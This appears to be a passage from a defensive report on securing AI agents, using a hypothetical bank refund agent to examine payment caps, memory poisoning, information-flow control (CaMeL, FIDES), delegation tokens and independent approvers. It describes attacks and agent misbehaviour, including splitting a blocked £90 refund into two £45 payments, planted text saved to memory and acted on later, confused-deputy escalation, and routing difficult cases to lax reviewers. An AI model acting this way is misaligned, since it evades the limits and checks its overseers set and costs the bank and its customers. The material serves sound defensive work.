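If the bank raised θ to 0.3, the link between the refund agent and its approver would disappear from the analysis, although the agent could still influence the approver. The link would also disappear at θ = 0.2 if the bank moved the ledger and the case notes into one small team, because the distance between them would shrink. So a reorganisation can make a system pass without changing what any agent can do.

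The theory also assigns zero distance to two actions on the same system, so its measure doesn't distinguish reading a ledger entry from deleting it, or a £5 credit from a £1 million credit. Parisel acknowledges that the model leaves out time, sequences of actions and financial loss, so it can't detect a split refund. The theory hasn't been tested empirically yet, and its only example is invented. For now, it is better suited to finding pairs of agents to review than to deciding how much money an agent may move.

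### A policy for the refund agent

The refund bank needs limits that add up payments over time. A short policy for the ledger might look like this:

| Part of the policy | Limit |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Post a credit of up to £50 to the account named in the case, after the rules engine returns "refund" |
| Cap per customer | £50 in any 30 days |
| Daily total | £2,000 across all customers |
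| Forbidden actions | Credit any other account; issue goodwill payments; change payment details; reverse or delete entries; alter this policy or its running totals |
| Anything else | Refuse |

The agent is still allowed to open cases, so it can again try to refund one £90 charge by requesting £45 in each of two cases. The table compares a per-transaction cap with the 30-day cap, assuming the customer has had no other refunds in that period.

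| Request | £50 cap per transaction | £50 cap per customer over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| First £45 | Paid, because £45 is under £50 | Paid, because £0 + £45 = £45 |
| Second £45 | Paid, because £45 is under £50 | Refused, because £45 + £45 = £90 |
| Total paid | £90 | £45 |

The agent couldn't get around the 30-day cap by splitting a refund into smaller pieces, because the customer can receive no more than £50 in total over that period. If the cap applied to each transaction instead, ten pieces could add up to £500. The 30-day cap still lets the first £45 refund through, so when it blocks the second, both cases should go to staff, who can decide whether the bank owes the customer £90 or nothing.

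The ledger, or another system that the agent can't alter, has to enforce a hard limit on the running total. Progent's rules could enforce the £50 limit on one credit, but they can't add up earlier payments because their conditions refer only to the arguments of the current call. The ledger must also update the total before it releases a payment. Otherwise, two simultaneous £45 requests could both be checked against a total of zero and pass. The total should cover all of a customer's accounts, or a customer with two accounts could receive twice as much.

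An agent could wait 30 days and pay the other half, but the rules engine still allows only three refunds in 12 months. Together, the two controls limit automatic refunds to £150 per customer a year.

The daily total protects the bank if the agent makes the same mistake with many customers. In the backlog of 300 complaints about £90 charges, a cap on each transaction would let the agent pay out £27,000. The 30-day cap would halve that to £13,500, if each complaint came from a different customer. The daily total would limit payouts to £2,000 a day, or £10,000 from Monday to Friday, even if nobody noticed the fault.

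These limits will delay some refunds that the bank should pay. A customer wrongly charged £35 twice in a month would get the first refund at once but wait for staff to approve the second. A £50 limit on the total refunded for each charge would avoid this and still stop the split. It works only if the ledger itself records which charge each credit repays, because an agent that misreads one £90 charge as two £45 charges would report the wrong charge. The daily total could also delay valid refunds. It covers 57 refunds of £35, so a group of customers making many false complaints could use it up and leave honest customers waiting until the next day.

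### Wrong policies, blocked work and bad decisions

A model that writes policies automatically may write a bad one, or an attacker may cause it to. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and warns that hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen a policy.

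Researchers have a fairly good defence against this manipulation. Progent's solver detects any loosening of an agent's permissions, so an attacker also needs someone to approve the change. Even when Shi and colleagues planted text telling the model to permit the attacker's tools and automatically approved every expansion, attack success rose only slightly. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which concerns coding agents, goes further by setting the limit of an agent's authority for a task before the agent reads any untrusted text. Any authority given to helper agents must fall within that limit.

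Progent and PAuth offer less protection against honest mistakes. If Progent's first policy is too broad, the solver will preserve the excess permissions. Sharma and colleagues argue that a bad translation in PAuth will usually block a legitimate payment rather than allow a harmful one, because PAuth blocks anything unexpected. Four models made no translation errors on the AgentDojo tasks, but Sharma and colleagues accept that errors may occur on more complex tasks.

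Both systems assume that whoever sets the task is honest, which is a problem for the refund bank. The manager may be honest, but the details of each task come from a customer. A model that wrote a policy from the complaint would be taking instructions from the person who wants the money. The bank should take the account number and the fee from its own records, and have people write the caps.

Strict policies can also block legitimate work. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that policy checks need comprehensive rules, and that errors in those rules can break a system or leave a gap. The benchmark results suggest the problem is manageable, but benchmark tasks are clearer than a backlog of muddled complaints, and only 26 of PAuth's 100 tasks needed five or more tool calls. Surapani and colleagues say there is no agreed way to evaluate these controls, and want researchers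 to report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

When Progent blocks an agent's tool call, by default it tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments" and carry on. This is useful if the agent has mistyped a file name, but it could lead an agent whose £90 refund was blocked to try two payments of £45. Progent can also stop the agent or refer the call to a person, and a bank should choose one of these options for payments.

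None of these systems prevents an agent from making a bad decision that its permissions allow. MiniScope doesn't cover misuse within a granted scope. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and they left two such attacks out of their tests because they steered a travel agent towards a real but unsuitable hotel. At the refund bank, an agent could close the complaint of a customer who was owed £35 without sending the ledger anything to check. A customer might also falsely claim to have been in hospital when a £35 fee fell due. If the agent accepts the claim and the rules engine approves the refund, the credit goes to the right account and stays under every cap. The policy limits the bank's loss, but the agent could detect the lie only if it read something that contradicted the customer.

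## Who decides what an agent reads before it acts?

An agent may have permission to read every policy, complaint and account history at the refund bank, but it will read only a few of them before it decides a case. The people who built its search tools determine some of what it reads, and the agent determines some by choosing what to look up. Customers also have an influence, because the agent has to read what they write.

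### How context changes a decision

Suppose a customer disputes a £35 late-payment fee because she was in hospital when the payment was due. The agent starts with the manager's instruction and her complaint. It then searches the policy library for "late fee hospital", queries a database for her recent transactions, opens her earlier messages and retrieves notes it saved from other cases.

A search tool typically ranks passages by how closely they match the query and returns the top few. The bank's 2023 refund policy mentions "hospital" and requires no proof beyond the customer's word. The current policy mentions "serious illness" and requires written proof. The search ranks the old policy first, so the agent requests a refund, and the rules engine approves it because the fee is under £50. If it had read the current policy, the same agent with the same permissions would probably have asked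 for proof.

The agent can also miss a record altogether. Suppose a fraud analyst has typed "under review, make no payments" into the fraud team's notes on a customer, but hasn't yet set the marker that the rules engine checks. The agent queries transactions but not notes, so it pays the customer.

### Records the employee may not see

A different problem arises when an agent reads too much and reveals information to someone who isn't allowed to see it. For example, a junior employee asks the agent why a complaint is taking so long. The employee can't open the fraud team's notes, but the agent's service account can, and the agent replies that the customer is under investigation. The agent has become a confused deputy, even though no attacker is involved.

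The remedy is to apply the employee's own access rights at retrieval, so that the search program passes the model only the records the employee could open. As with payment limits, an instruction to the model would be a weaker safeguard.

Agents also combine records that different people may read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a rule for this: only people entitled to read every source may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read a complaint, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read the fraud notes, the readers of a summary of both are

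{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

But access rights can make the problem of missing records worse. If the junior employee asks the agent to settle the complaint, the agent can no longer see the fraud notes and may pay. The bank could have a separate program read the notes and return only "hold" or "proceed". The program should also return "hold" for ordinary delays, or the word will reveal the investigation.

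The agent works on the backlog on behalf of a manager who can read almost anything. The manager's access rights do little to limit what the agent reads, so the bank should also restrict each search to the customer whose case is open.

### Planted text that waits in memory

Prompt injection can take effect long after the agent reads the hostile text if the agent saves it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes an agent's memory with two equations:

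M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t))

c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t))

When an agent has memory that lasts between sessions, one process turns the record of what it did and read in each session into saved notes. When a new session begins, another process selects the notes that seem relevant to the new request and adds them to the agent's context. Hostile text in a document that the agent reads becomes part of the session record, so it may be saved in the notes and retrieved weeks later. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) calls this sleeper memory poisoning. An attacker can do this without access to the memory itself by putting the text in a document that the agent will read.

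Girrens and Wang (2026) give an example in *SPA*. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details, which include an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday", and the money goes to the attacker. The invoice doesn't have to contain an instruction, because the attacker's account number is enough to misdirect the payment.

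The refund bank's ledger would reject a credit to another account, so an attacker might target the agent's judgement instead. A complaint could include the sentence "the bank accepts hospital claims without proof". If the agent saves this in a case summary without recording that a customer wrote it, it may later read the sentence as a note about bank policy.

Such attacks have reached real products. One of the 11 cases that Christodorescu and colleagues describe targeted ChatGPT's long-term memory. How often they would work against a bank is less clear. MINJA's developers reported that their attack planted its text more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that they tested it largely in idealised or controlled settings. Another attack works only if the agent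 stores the same text hundreds of times, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), and a memory system that removes duplicates would prevent that.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes more freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered attacks through these notes.

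### Controlling what the agent reads

The bank can restrict searches for policy documents to an approved library in which every document has an owner, a start date and an end date. If the bank charged a fee in March and changed its policy in May, the March policy may govern the refund, so the search should return the version in force on the date of the charge rather than the newest one. The owner also has to remove old copies from shared folders, or the agent may find them.

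Some records are too important to leave to a search. The ledger could refuse a credit unless the agent has opened the fraud notes for that customer in the past ten minutes. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check rules of this kind before an agent does anything. Their agent writes its whole plan as a short program, and a model checker, a tool that examines every path through a program, looks for one that breaks the rule. For the refund, the rule could be

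A[¬post_credit U read_fraud_notes]

which means that on every path the agent must read the fraud notes, and must not post a credit until it has. If the checker finds a path that skips the notes, it returns that path to the agent, which can repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan. It also can't make the agent pay attention to the notes once it has opened them.

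Each note in the agent's memory needs an expiry date and a record of where it came from. The bank might delete notes about a case 30 days after closing it, and have a person review any note that would change how the agent treats other customers. The simplest option would be to give the refund agent no memory between cases. The agent would lose some useful information, such as which branch is slow to send documents, but the bank could put that in an approved guide.

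Finally, the bank needs a log of what the agent read, including its search terms, the version of each document and the results it didn't open. After a bad refund, an investigator could see whether the agent never found the current policy or found it and ignored it. The log won't show which document swayed the decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence, stresses that unsafe behaviour can come from how a piece of text influences the agent, not just from its content. The investigator may have to rerun the case without a document to see whether it mattered. The log will also contain private records, so it needs its own access limits.

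A log can help prevent leaks as well as explain them. The system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) logs the records an agent has read. When the agent tries to send a message, a program outside the model checks the recipient against that log. Because the check doesn't depend on the message's wording, it can catch a leak even when the agent has paraphrased the records.

### Labels that follow the data

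Information-flow control applies this idea to everything an agent handles. Each piece of data carries a label for its origin (trusted or untrusted) and another for its sensitivity (public or secret). Anything derived from several pieces takes the most restrictive label among them, so a summary of a trusted policy document and an untrusted complaint is untrusted. Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. The first allows an agent to take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The second allows it to send information only to people entitled to read it.

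If applied simply, these policies would make the refund agent useless, because reading one complaint would make its whole context untrusted and it could then pay nobody. Two systems from 2025 try to avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and others, uses two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks every tool call. For the hospital complaint, the program might fetch the letter, have the quarantined model extract the reason, look up the policy and then either request a refund or ask for proof. A hostile sentence in the letter could change the extracted reason, but it couldn't add a step that emails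 the customer's history to a stranger.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. If the planning model reads the contents itself, its context becomes untrusted and FIDES's policies restrict what it may do next.

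FIDES can also label an answer by how much information it can carry. A yes or no has little room for a hidden instruction, so a bank could let the agent act on one even if it came from untrusted text. That makes sense for deciding whether an email contains a meeting request, but a refund decision may itself be a single yes or no. CaMeL has a similar weakness, because untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs. A dishonest customer could get a refund just by supplying data that leads the agent to the branch that pays it.

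### What the protection costs

Researchers have tested both systems on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests by other teams confirmed the security but found a much larger drop in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Kairos* (2026) tested CaMeL with its security policies enforced and also found a large drop.

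The table shows how results changed when researchers added each protection. For SPA, a 2026 system described below, the baseline is a version that lacks label checks but already hides untrusted data from the planning model.

| Protection and test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, all task groups (*Kairos*) | 28.3% → 0.4% | 87.0% → 40.4% |
| FIDES, banking tasks (Costa and colleagues) | 48 → 0 | 98.8% → 52.5% |
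| SPA, single requests (Girrens and Wang) | 0.4% → 0.0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| SPA, linked requests (Girrens and Wang) | 0.3% → 0.2% | 62.5% → 35.3% |

FIDES still did better than adding the policies to an ordinary agent, which cut completed banking tasks to 37.5%. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. The perfect security score is also partly due to the labels, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A bank has to guess which fields attackers will use.

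Stronger models lose fewer tasks when they run under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL, without its policies, on teams of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% against Fable 5 with no protection. These low rates could mean that the two models need CaMeL less, or only that the benchmark's attacks are out of date. A bank can therefore measure fairly well how many tasks it would lose by using CaMeL, but not how many attacks it would avoid.

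Labels can also spread until every piece of data has every label and they stop being useful, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls "label explosion". The paper recommends adding information-flow control on top of least privilege. The refund bank would first limit tool calls, then use labels to restrict what a complaint can influence within those limits.

### The 2026 successors

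SPA extends labels to memory by saving the results of each request with their labels. It shows the planning model only a description of what it has saved. In the invoice example, the agent could find Monday's invoice on Tuesday, but the account number would still be labeled untrusted, so the label check could block the payment. Girrens and Wang concede that their test barely covers delayed attacks. Even when the planning model could read saved values without label checks, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time.

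*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a system that Microsoft researchers built on FIDES to reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Prudentia gives the agent the policies so that it can plan around them. The agent can also ask a person to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the person endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions. With the model o4-mini, the number of approvals and endorsements across successful AgentDojo tasks fell from 36.8 with FIDES to 19.2, while completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%. This approach relies on the person reading the email properly, because one careless endorsement also lets a hidden instruction through.

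*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies a gap in CaMeL's tracking, which can miss a secret leaked through a step that a program doesn't take. Suppose a program marks a customer as "rich" and removes the mark only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret, even though it reveals the balance. Garby and colleagues built a system with computer-checked proofs that labels propagate correctly. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, and in both successful attacks the agent's own plan had endorsed the untrusted data. The system completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without its policies, and turning those policies on halved the number CaMeL completed.

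The refund bank can't avoid endorsement entirely, because the reason for a refund has to come from the customer. It could let the agent endorse one narrow fact, such as the dates on a hospital letter, after a program has confirmed them with the hospital, and keep treating the rest of the complaint as untrusted.

### Trusted data can still be wrong

These labels would not have helped with the outdated refund policy, which was trusted because it came from the bank's own library and which the agent was entitled to read. They also would not have helped with the missing fraud note, since a label can restrict an action only if the agent has retrieved the labelled data. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control doesn't prevent hallucinations or misinterpretations, so it can replace human approval only where the purpose of that approval is security.

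One of the FIDES banking tests shows how an agent can follow the policies and still decide on too little evidence. The task was to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the agent the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions, because an outsider could have written them. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without seeing any description. The benchmark counted this as a success, but a description such as "house deposit" might have explained the payment.

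Hiding data can also stop an agent from noticing that it has the wrong record. In the maintenance tasks, some agents that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a similar machine or period. The agent in charge had written its program before seeing the reply, so it sometimes carried on with the wrong data. A refund agent could receive April's statement when it asked for March's. A simple program could catch that by comparing the dates, but the bank would have to think of the check beforehand.

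The bank could check how often its agent reads too little by taking 200 closed complaints and asking experienced staff to list the records they would need for each, without seeing the agent's log. Comparing their lists with the log would show which records the agent tends to miss. If it missed the fraud notes in 12 cases, the bank could require it to read those notes, even if all 12 refunds happened to be correct.

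## Who answers for work that an agent passes on?

Instead of settling a complaint itself, the refund agent can send the details of a fee to the rules engine, put the case in a queue for staff, ask another of the bank's agents for help, or create a sub-agent, a temporary agent for one task. Routing means choosing where a case goes, while delegation means handing over a task along with some authority to do it.

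The rules engine receives a few fields and returns a fixed answer, so sending it work adds little risk. A member of staff works under a personal login, within limits the bank has already set. Another agent has its own permissions, which may be wider than the refund agent's. A sub-agent starts with no permissions, so the refund agent or the software that runs it has to grant some. The customer will hold the bank responsible wherever the case is sent, but the bank needs to know which of its employees answers for each step.

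### Three bad handovers

Suppose a customer sends a 40-page letter, and the refund agent creates a sub-agent to summarise it. By default, the software copies the refund agent's credential to the sub-agent. The sub-agent only needs to read one file, but it can now post credits and write to customers. A prompt injection in the letter could therefore cause the sub-agent to make a payment, which the ledger would record under the refund agent's name.

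In another case, the bank lets one agent prepare refunds of between £50 and £200 and a second agent approve them. The agents have different names and service accounts, so the process appears to segregate duties. But both use the same model, and the approver reads only the preparer's summary. If the model tends to confuse the date of a charge with the date a payment was due, the preparer may make that mistake and the approver may repeat it instead of catching it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analysis that says a human cannot approve their own request, but agents in effect can, "by routing through one another".

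In the third case, the agent can send complaints to either of two staff queues. Specialists check the evidence and take three weeks, while a general team approves most cases the same day. The agent has to clear the backlog by Friday, so it sends the complaint from the customer who was in hospital to the general team. A person decides her case, and the agent never exceeds its permissions. But if the agent does this with every difficult complaint, the cases that most need checking will go to the team that checks less thoroughly.

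### Acting as someone or on their behalf

A program usually proves its authority to another system with a token, a digital credential that lists what the holder may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a standard way to swap one token for another. It covers impersonation, in which a program acts as the user, and delegation, in which it acts on the user's behalf.

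If the refund agent impersonates the manager, its token names only the manager. This hides who did what, as a shared service account does. A delegation token names the manager as the person who gave the authority and the agent as the one using it. The bank should use delegation so that its records don't attribute everything the agent does to the manager.

Longer chains are harder to record. The standard lets a token list earlier parties but has no common rules for preserving and checking that list from one exchange to the next, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The rules they propose are still a draft. *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that would let every system along a chain trace authority back to a person. The user's task can also get lost. Surapani and colleagues describe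 agents that pass on only a partial summary of it, so the last agent makes a tool call with a valid credential but no link to what the user authorised.

In most designs, an agent should never pass on more authority than it has. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two ways to do this. An agent can ask a central server for a narrower token each time it delegates, or it can make the narrower token itself. A central server gives the bank one place to refuse a request, but work stops if the server fails. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that agents can narrow themselves. Each token lists the tools an agent may use and limits on their arguments, such as an amount. An agent can derive a new token with equal or narrower authority that expires no later than the original.

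The bank can also limit the number of handovers. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a limit of zero forbids an agent from passing on its authority, and a limit of one allows a single handover. When the bank withdraws authority, everyone further down the chain should lose it too. *AGENTCAP* (2026) therefore checks every link for revocation each time an agent uses a token.

### The permissions left after each handover

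Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a formula for shrinking authority:

S(new agent) = S(current agent) ⊓ S(new agent's role)

S is an agent's scope: the records it may use, the actions it may take, the classes of data it may see and the combinations of actions it must avoid. The operation ⊓ keeps only the permissions found in both scopes, but every prohibition found in either. Software outside the model does the calculation.

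Suppose the manager delegates the backlog to the refund agent, which gives case 8812 to a case agent. Once the rules engine approves a £35 refund, the case agent creates a sub-agent to post it.

| Holder | Records | Actions | Most it can pay | Further handovers | Authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | All complaints | Read, query the rules engine, post credits, write to customers, close cases, change staff rotas | £5,000 a day | 3 | When the manager changes jobs |
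| Refund agent | The backlog | Read, query the rules engine, post credits, write to customers, close cases | £2,000 a day, £50 a credit | 2 | Friday at 5 p.m. |
| Case agent | Case 8812 | Read, query the rules engine, post credits | £35 | 1 | When the case closes, or after an hour |
| Posting sub-agent | Account number and fee in case 8812 | Post credits | One credit of £35 | 0 | After the credit, or after a minute |

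The bank's standard role for a posting sub-agent may also include reversing credits. The case agent cannot reverse them, so the calculation removes that permission:

{read, query the rules engine, post credits} ∩ {post credits, reverse credits} = {post credits}

The payment limits have to cover all the agents together. If the refund agent created 100 case agents and each received its own £2,000 daily limit, they could pay out £200,000 a day. Bidun Group's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, recommends applying approval thresholds the same way, to the combined effect of the "delegation tree" over a set period. A delegation tree is an agent and everything it creates.

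Muruaga tested the design on 99 chains of two to eight handovers, and it allowed or refused each request as expected. In a separate test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, Muruaga inserted the harmful tool call directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The system reduced the success rate of attempts to send money to an attacker from 75.0% to zero. For attempts to tamper with scheduled payments, the rate fell from 87.5% to 12.5%. Some still succeeded partly because the system could not always distinguish tampering from changes the user had requested.

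The agents completed 68.8% of the banking tasks without the system, 50.0% with it, and 58.8% when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. The system also doesn't check details such as amounts, and it loses its record of earlier actions when a new session starts. Enforcing the £35 limit in the table would therefore require a token like Niyikiza's or a check in the ledger.

### When an agent asks a more powerful one

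Shrinking authority stops an agent from giving away permissions it doesn't have, but the agent can still ask another agent that has them to act for it. Suppose the refund agent cannot change a customer's address, but the bank's records agent can. A manipulated refund agent could ask the records agent to make the change. If the records agent assumes that requests from other agents are legitimate, it becomes a confused deputy.

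Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built a system called SEAgent to block such requests. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules decide what each program may do, whatever the program itself would allow. SEAgent works in three steps:

1. **Label.** Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trusted or private. Agents and databases have labels for trust, and databases also have one for privacy.
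2. **Trace.** As the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of the information passing between users, agents, tools and databases.
3. **Check.** Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with a list of policies, which can allow the call, block it or ask the user.

One policy blocks any path that starts with an unverified agent and ends at a tool above the lowest sensitivity level. It applies no matter how many trusted agents are in between, so an unverified agent can't avoid the block by asking a trusted one to call the tool.

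On the prompt injection benchmark AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also blocked every attack in InjecAgent, another such benchmark. In a test of ordinary tasks, it wrongly blocked none of those that needed one or two tools and about 5% of those that needed more. Checking the policies took less than a hundredth of a second on average.

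The evidence for teams of agents is much thinner. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so they worked through one example attack, which SEAgent blocked. They also tested SEAgent on ordinary travel and mortgage tasks, where teams using it met slightly more of their goals than unprotected teams. But that test left out the labels and policies, so it doesn't show how often SEAgent would block a legitimate handover.

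A bank would need to change some of SEAgent's settings. SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, but the bank should refuse unexpected payments. A user can also choose "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception, and a manager in a hurry shouldn't have that option. SEAgent has the same problem as simple information-flow labels, because one of its policies would block every refund if the bank marked complaints as unverified. Its labels also stay fixed while the agents run, so an agent that starts behaving oddly remains "trusted" until someone relabels it.

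### Do two copies of a model make the same mistakes?

Two copies of one model often make the same mistakes, though researchers have measured this mainly outside banking. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small models on questions about medical images. A fresh copy of each model judged wrong answers without knowing which model had written them. Its odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the same model had written it. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to answer the question again didn't help much, because it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

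The effect on a refund process depends on how many of the preparer's mistakes the approver accepts:

wrong decisions approved = cases × share the preparer gets wrong × share of those the approver accepts

Suppose the preparer gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong. An approver that accepts 10% of these would let 20 through. Jin and colleagues' checkers accepted 71% of wrong answers on average, and at that rate the approver would let 142 through. Larger models working with text might do better, so the bank would have to measure its own approver's rate.

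Having a different model review the work can catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by fresh copies of that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by a fresh copy and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. The two same-model reviews overlapped on about half of the errors they found between them. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer.

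Changing the model doesn't guarantee independence, because different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, which is a problem for a bank that buys the two best models to check each other's work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

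*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a more practical test, in which researchers replaced the checking model with a larger one from another developer. Serious errors did not fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an improvement.

A checker's task may matter as much as its model. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker using the same model as the agent it checks can still improve results if it focuses on specific claims and looks for new evidence. In payment tests, *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that having approvers read different records made them more independent than adding more approvers did, and that adding a rules engine also helped.

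At the refund bank, the approver should therefore get the fee from the card system and find the policy on its own, without relying on the preparer's summary. Bidun Group argues that approving agents should also be outside the delegation tree that produced the work.

To test the arrangement, the bank could give both agents 500 old complaints that experienced staff have already decided. It should count how many of the preparer's mistakes the approver accepts and how many of the preparer's correct decisions the approver rejects. If the approver accepts most of the mistakes, the bank should send those kinds of cases to a person.

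### Making an approval count

An approval also has to apply to the payment the bank actually makes. Jing's system uses four roles: a planner proposes an action, a gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor carries it out and an auditor reviews the record. Each approval works once and only for the exact action the gate checked. An early version let an agent replace a file after approval, and another version let it reuse some old approvals. Jing missed both faults when reviewing the design and found them by running tests.

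With the full system, attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% when the agent could act directly. Much of the improvement came from restricting what the agent's programs could reach on the computer. The system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Three AI models that were only told to require approval permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. Jing tested computer commands and excluded collusion between agents, so the results don't show how well the design would separate two agents handling refunds.

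The approval for a £35 refund to account 20417 should specify the case, the charge, the account and the amount. The ledger should reject the approval if the amount changes to £350 or if an agent tries to use it twice.

### Routes the agent cannot rewrite

The bank should decide which cases go to which queue and keep those rules where the agent can't edit them. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that two people sign each policy and that agents have no write access to the place where the bank stores it. The refund bank's rules might be:

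| Case | Destination |
|---|---|
| The fraud team has a note on the customer | Fraud team |
| The customer gives illness or bereavement as the reason | Specialist team |
| The bank charged the same fee twice, and it is under £50 | Rules engine |
| Anything else | Specialist team |

The agent could ask for a stricter check than the rules require, but not a weaker one. It could still misroute a case by misreading the letter and reporting that the customer hadn't mentioned an illness. The routing program should use the bank's own records where possible, and staff should reread a sample of the cases the agent classified as simple.

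Sending everything to the strictest reviewers can also fail. In a supplement to its response, Bidun Group describes a system it designed for reviewing agents before firms use them. The first design sent every agent to the highest level of review, so a scheduling assistant went to the same committee as a trading agent. Bidun Group concluded that this would either overwhelm the committee or encourage people to use agents without registering them. It now recommends a simple registration step for every agent, with the depth of review based on the most the agent and its sub-agents could do.

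The content of a handover matters too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives a hypothetical example in which a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. A form with a blank "departure airport" field would have made the booking agent stop and ask. The refund agent should likewise fill in a form with the charge, the customer's reason, the evidence it found and the question it needs answered.

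### A named owner and a usable record

Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent its own identifier, linked to a named person who oversees the agent's configuration and behaviour. In a post based on comments about its agent identity paper, NIST also warns against sharing credentials. But a bank can't put a sub-agent that lasts 90 seconds through a full approval process. Bidun Group suggests registering the agent that creates the sub-agents, giving each sub-agent a temporary identity under its parent's, and logging every delegation.

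The refund agent's owner would then answer for the agent, its sub-agents and the permissions they receive. The manager would answer for the goal, and a member of staff who approved a refund would answer for that decision. The bank needs to assign these roles in advance because, as Reid and colleagues note, harm can result from many reasonable steps with no single decisive mistake. The owner also needs to be able to stop the agent and every sub-agent below it. Sub-agents can keep running after their parent stops, so shutting down the parent should shut them down too, and a time limit should stop any that remain.

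A log entry reading "sub-agent posted £35" doesn't show that the sub-agent had authority to do so. In *Response to Consultation*, another submission to the Financial Stability Board, Thomas W recommends recording where the authority came from, what it covered, when it expired and whether anyone had revoked it. An outsider should be able to check the record without trusting the system that produced it. In case 8812, an investigator should be able to trace the payment back from the sub-agent through the case agent and the refund agent to the manager, and see what each passed on.

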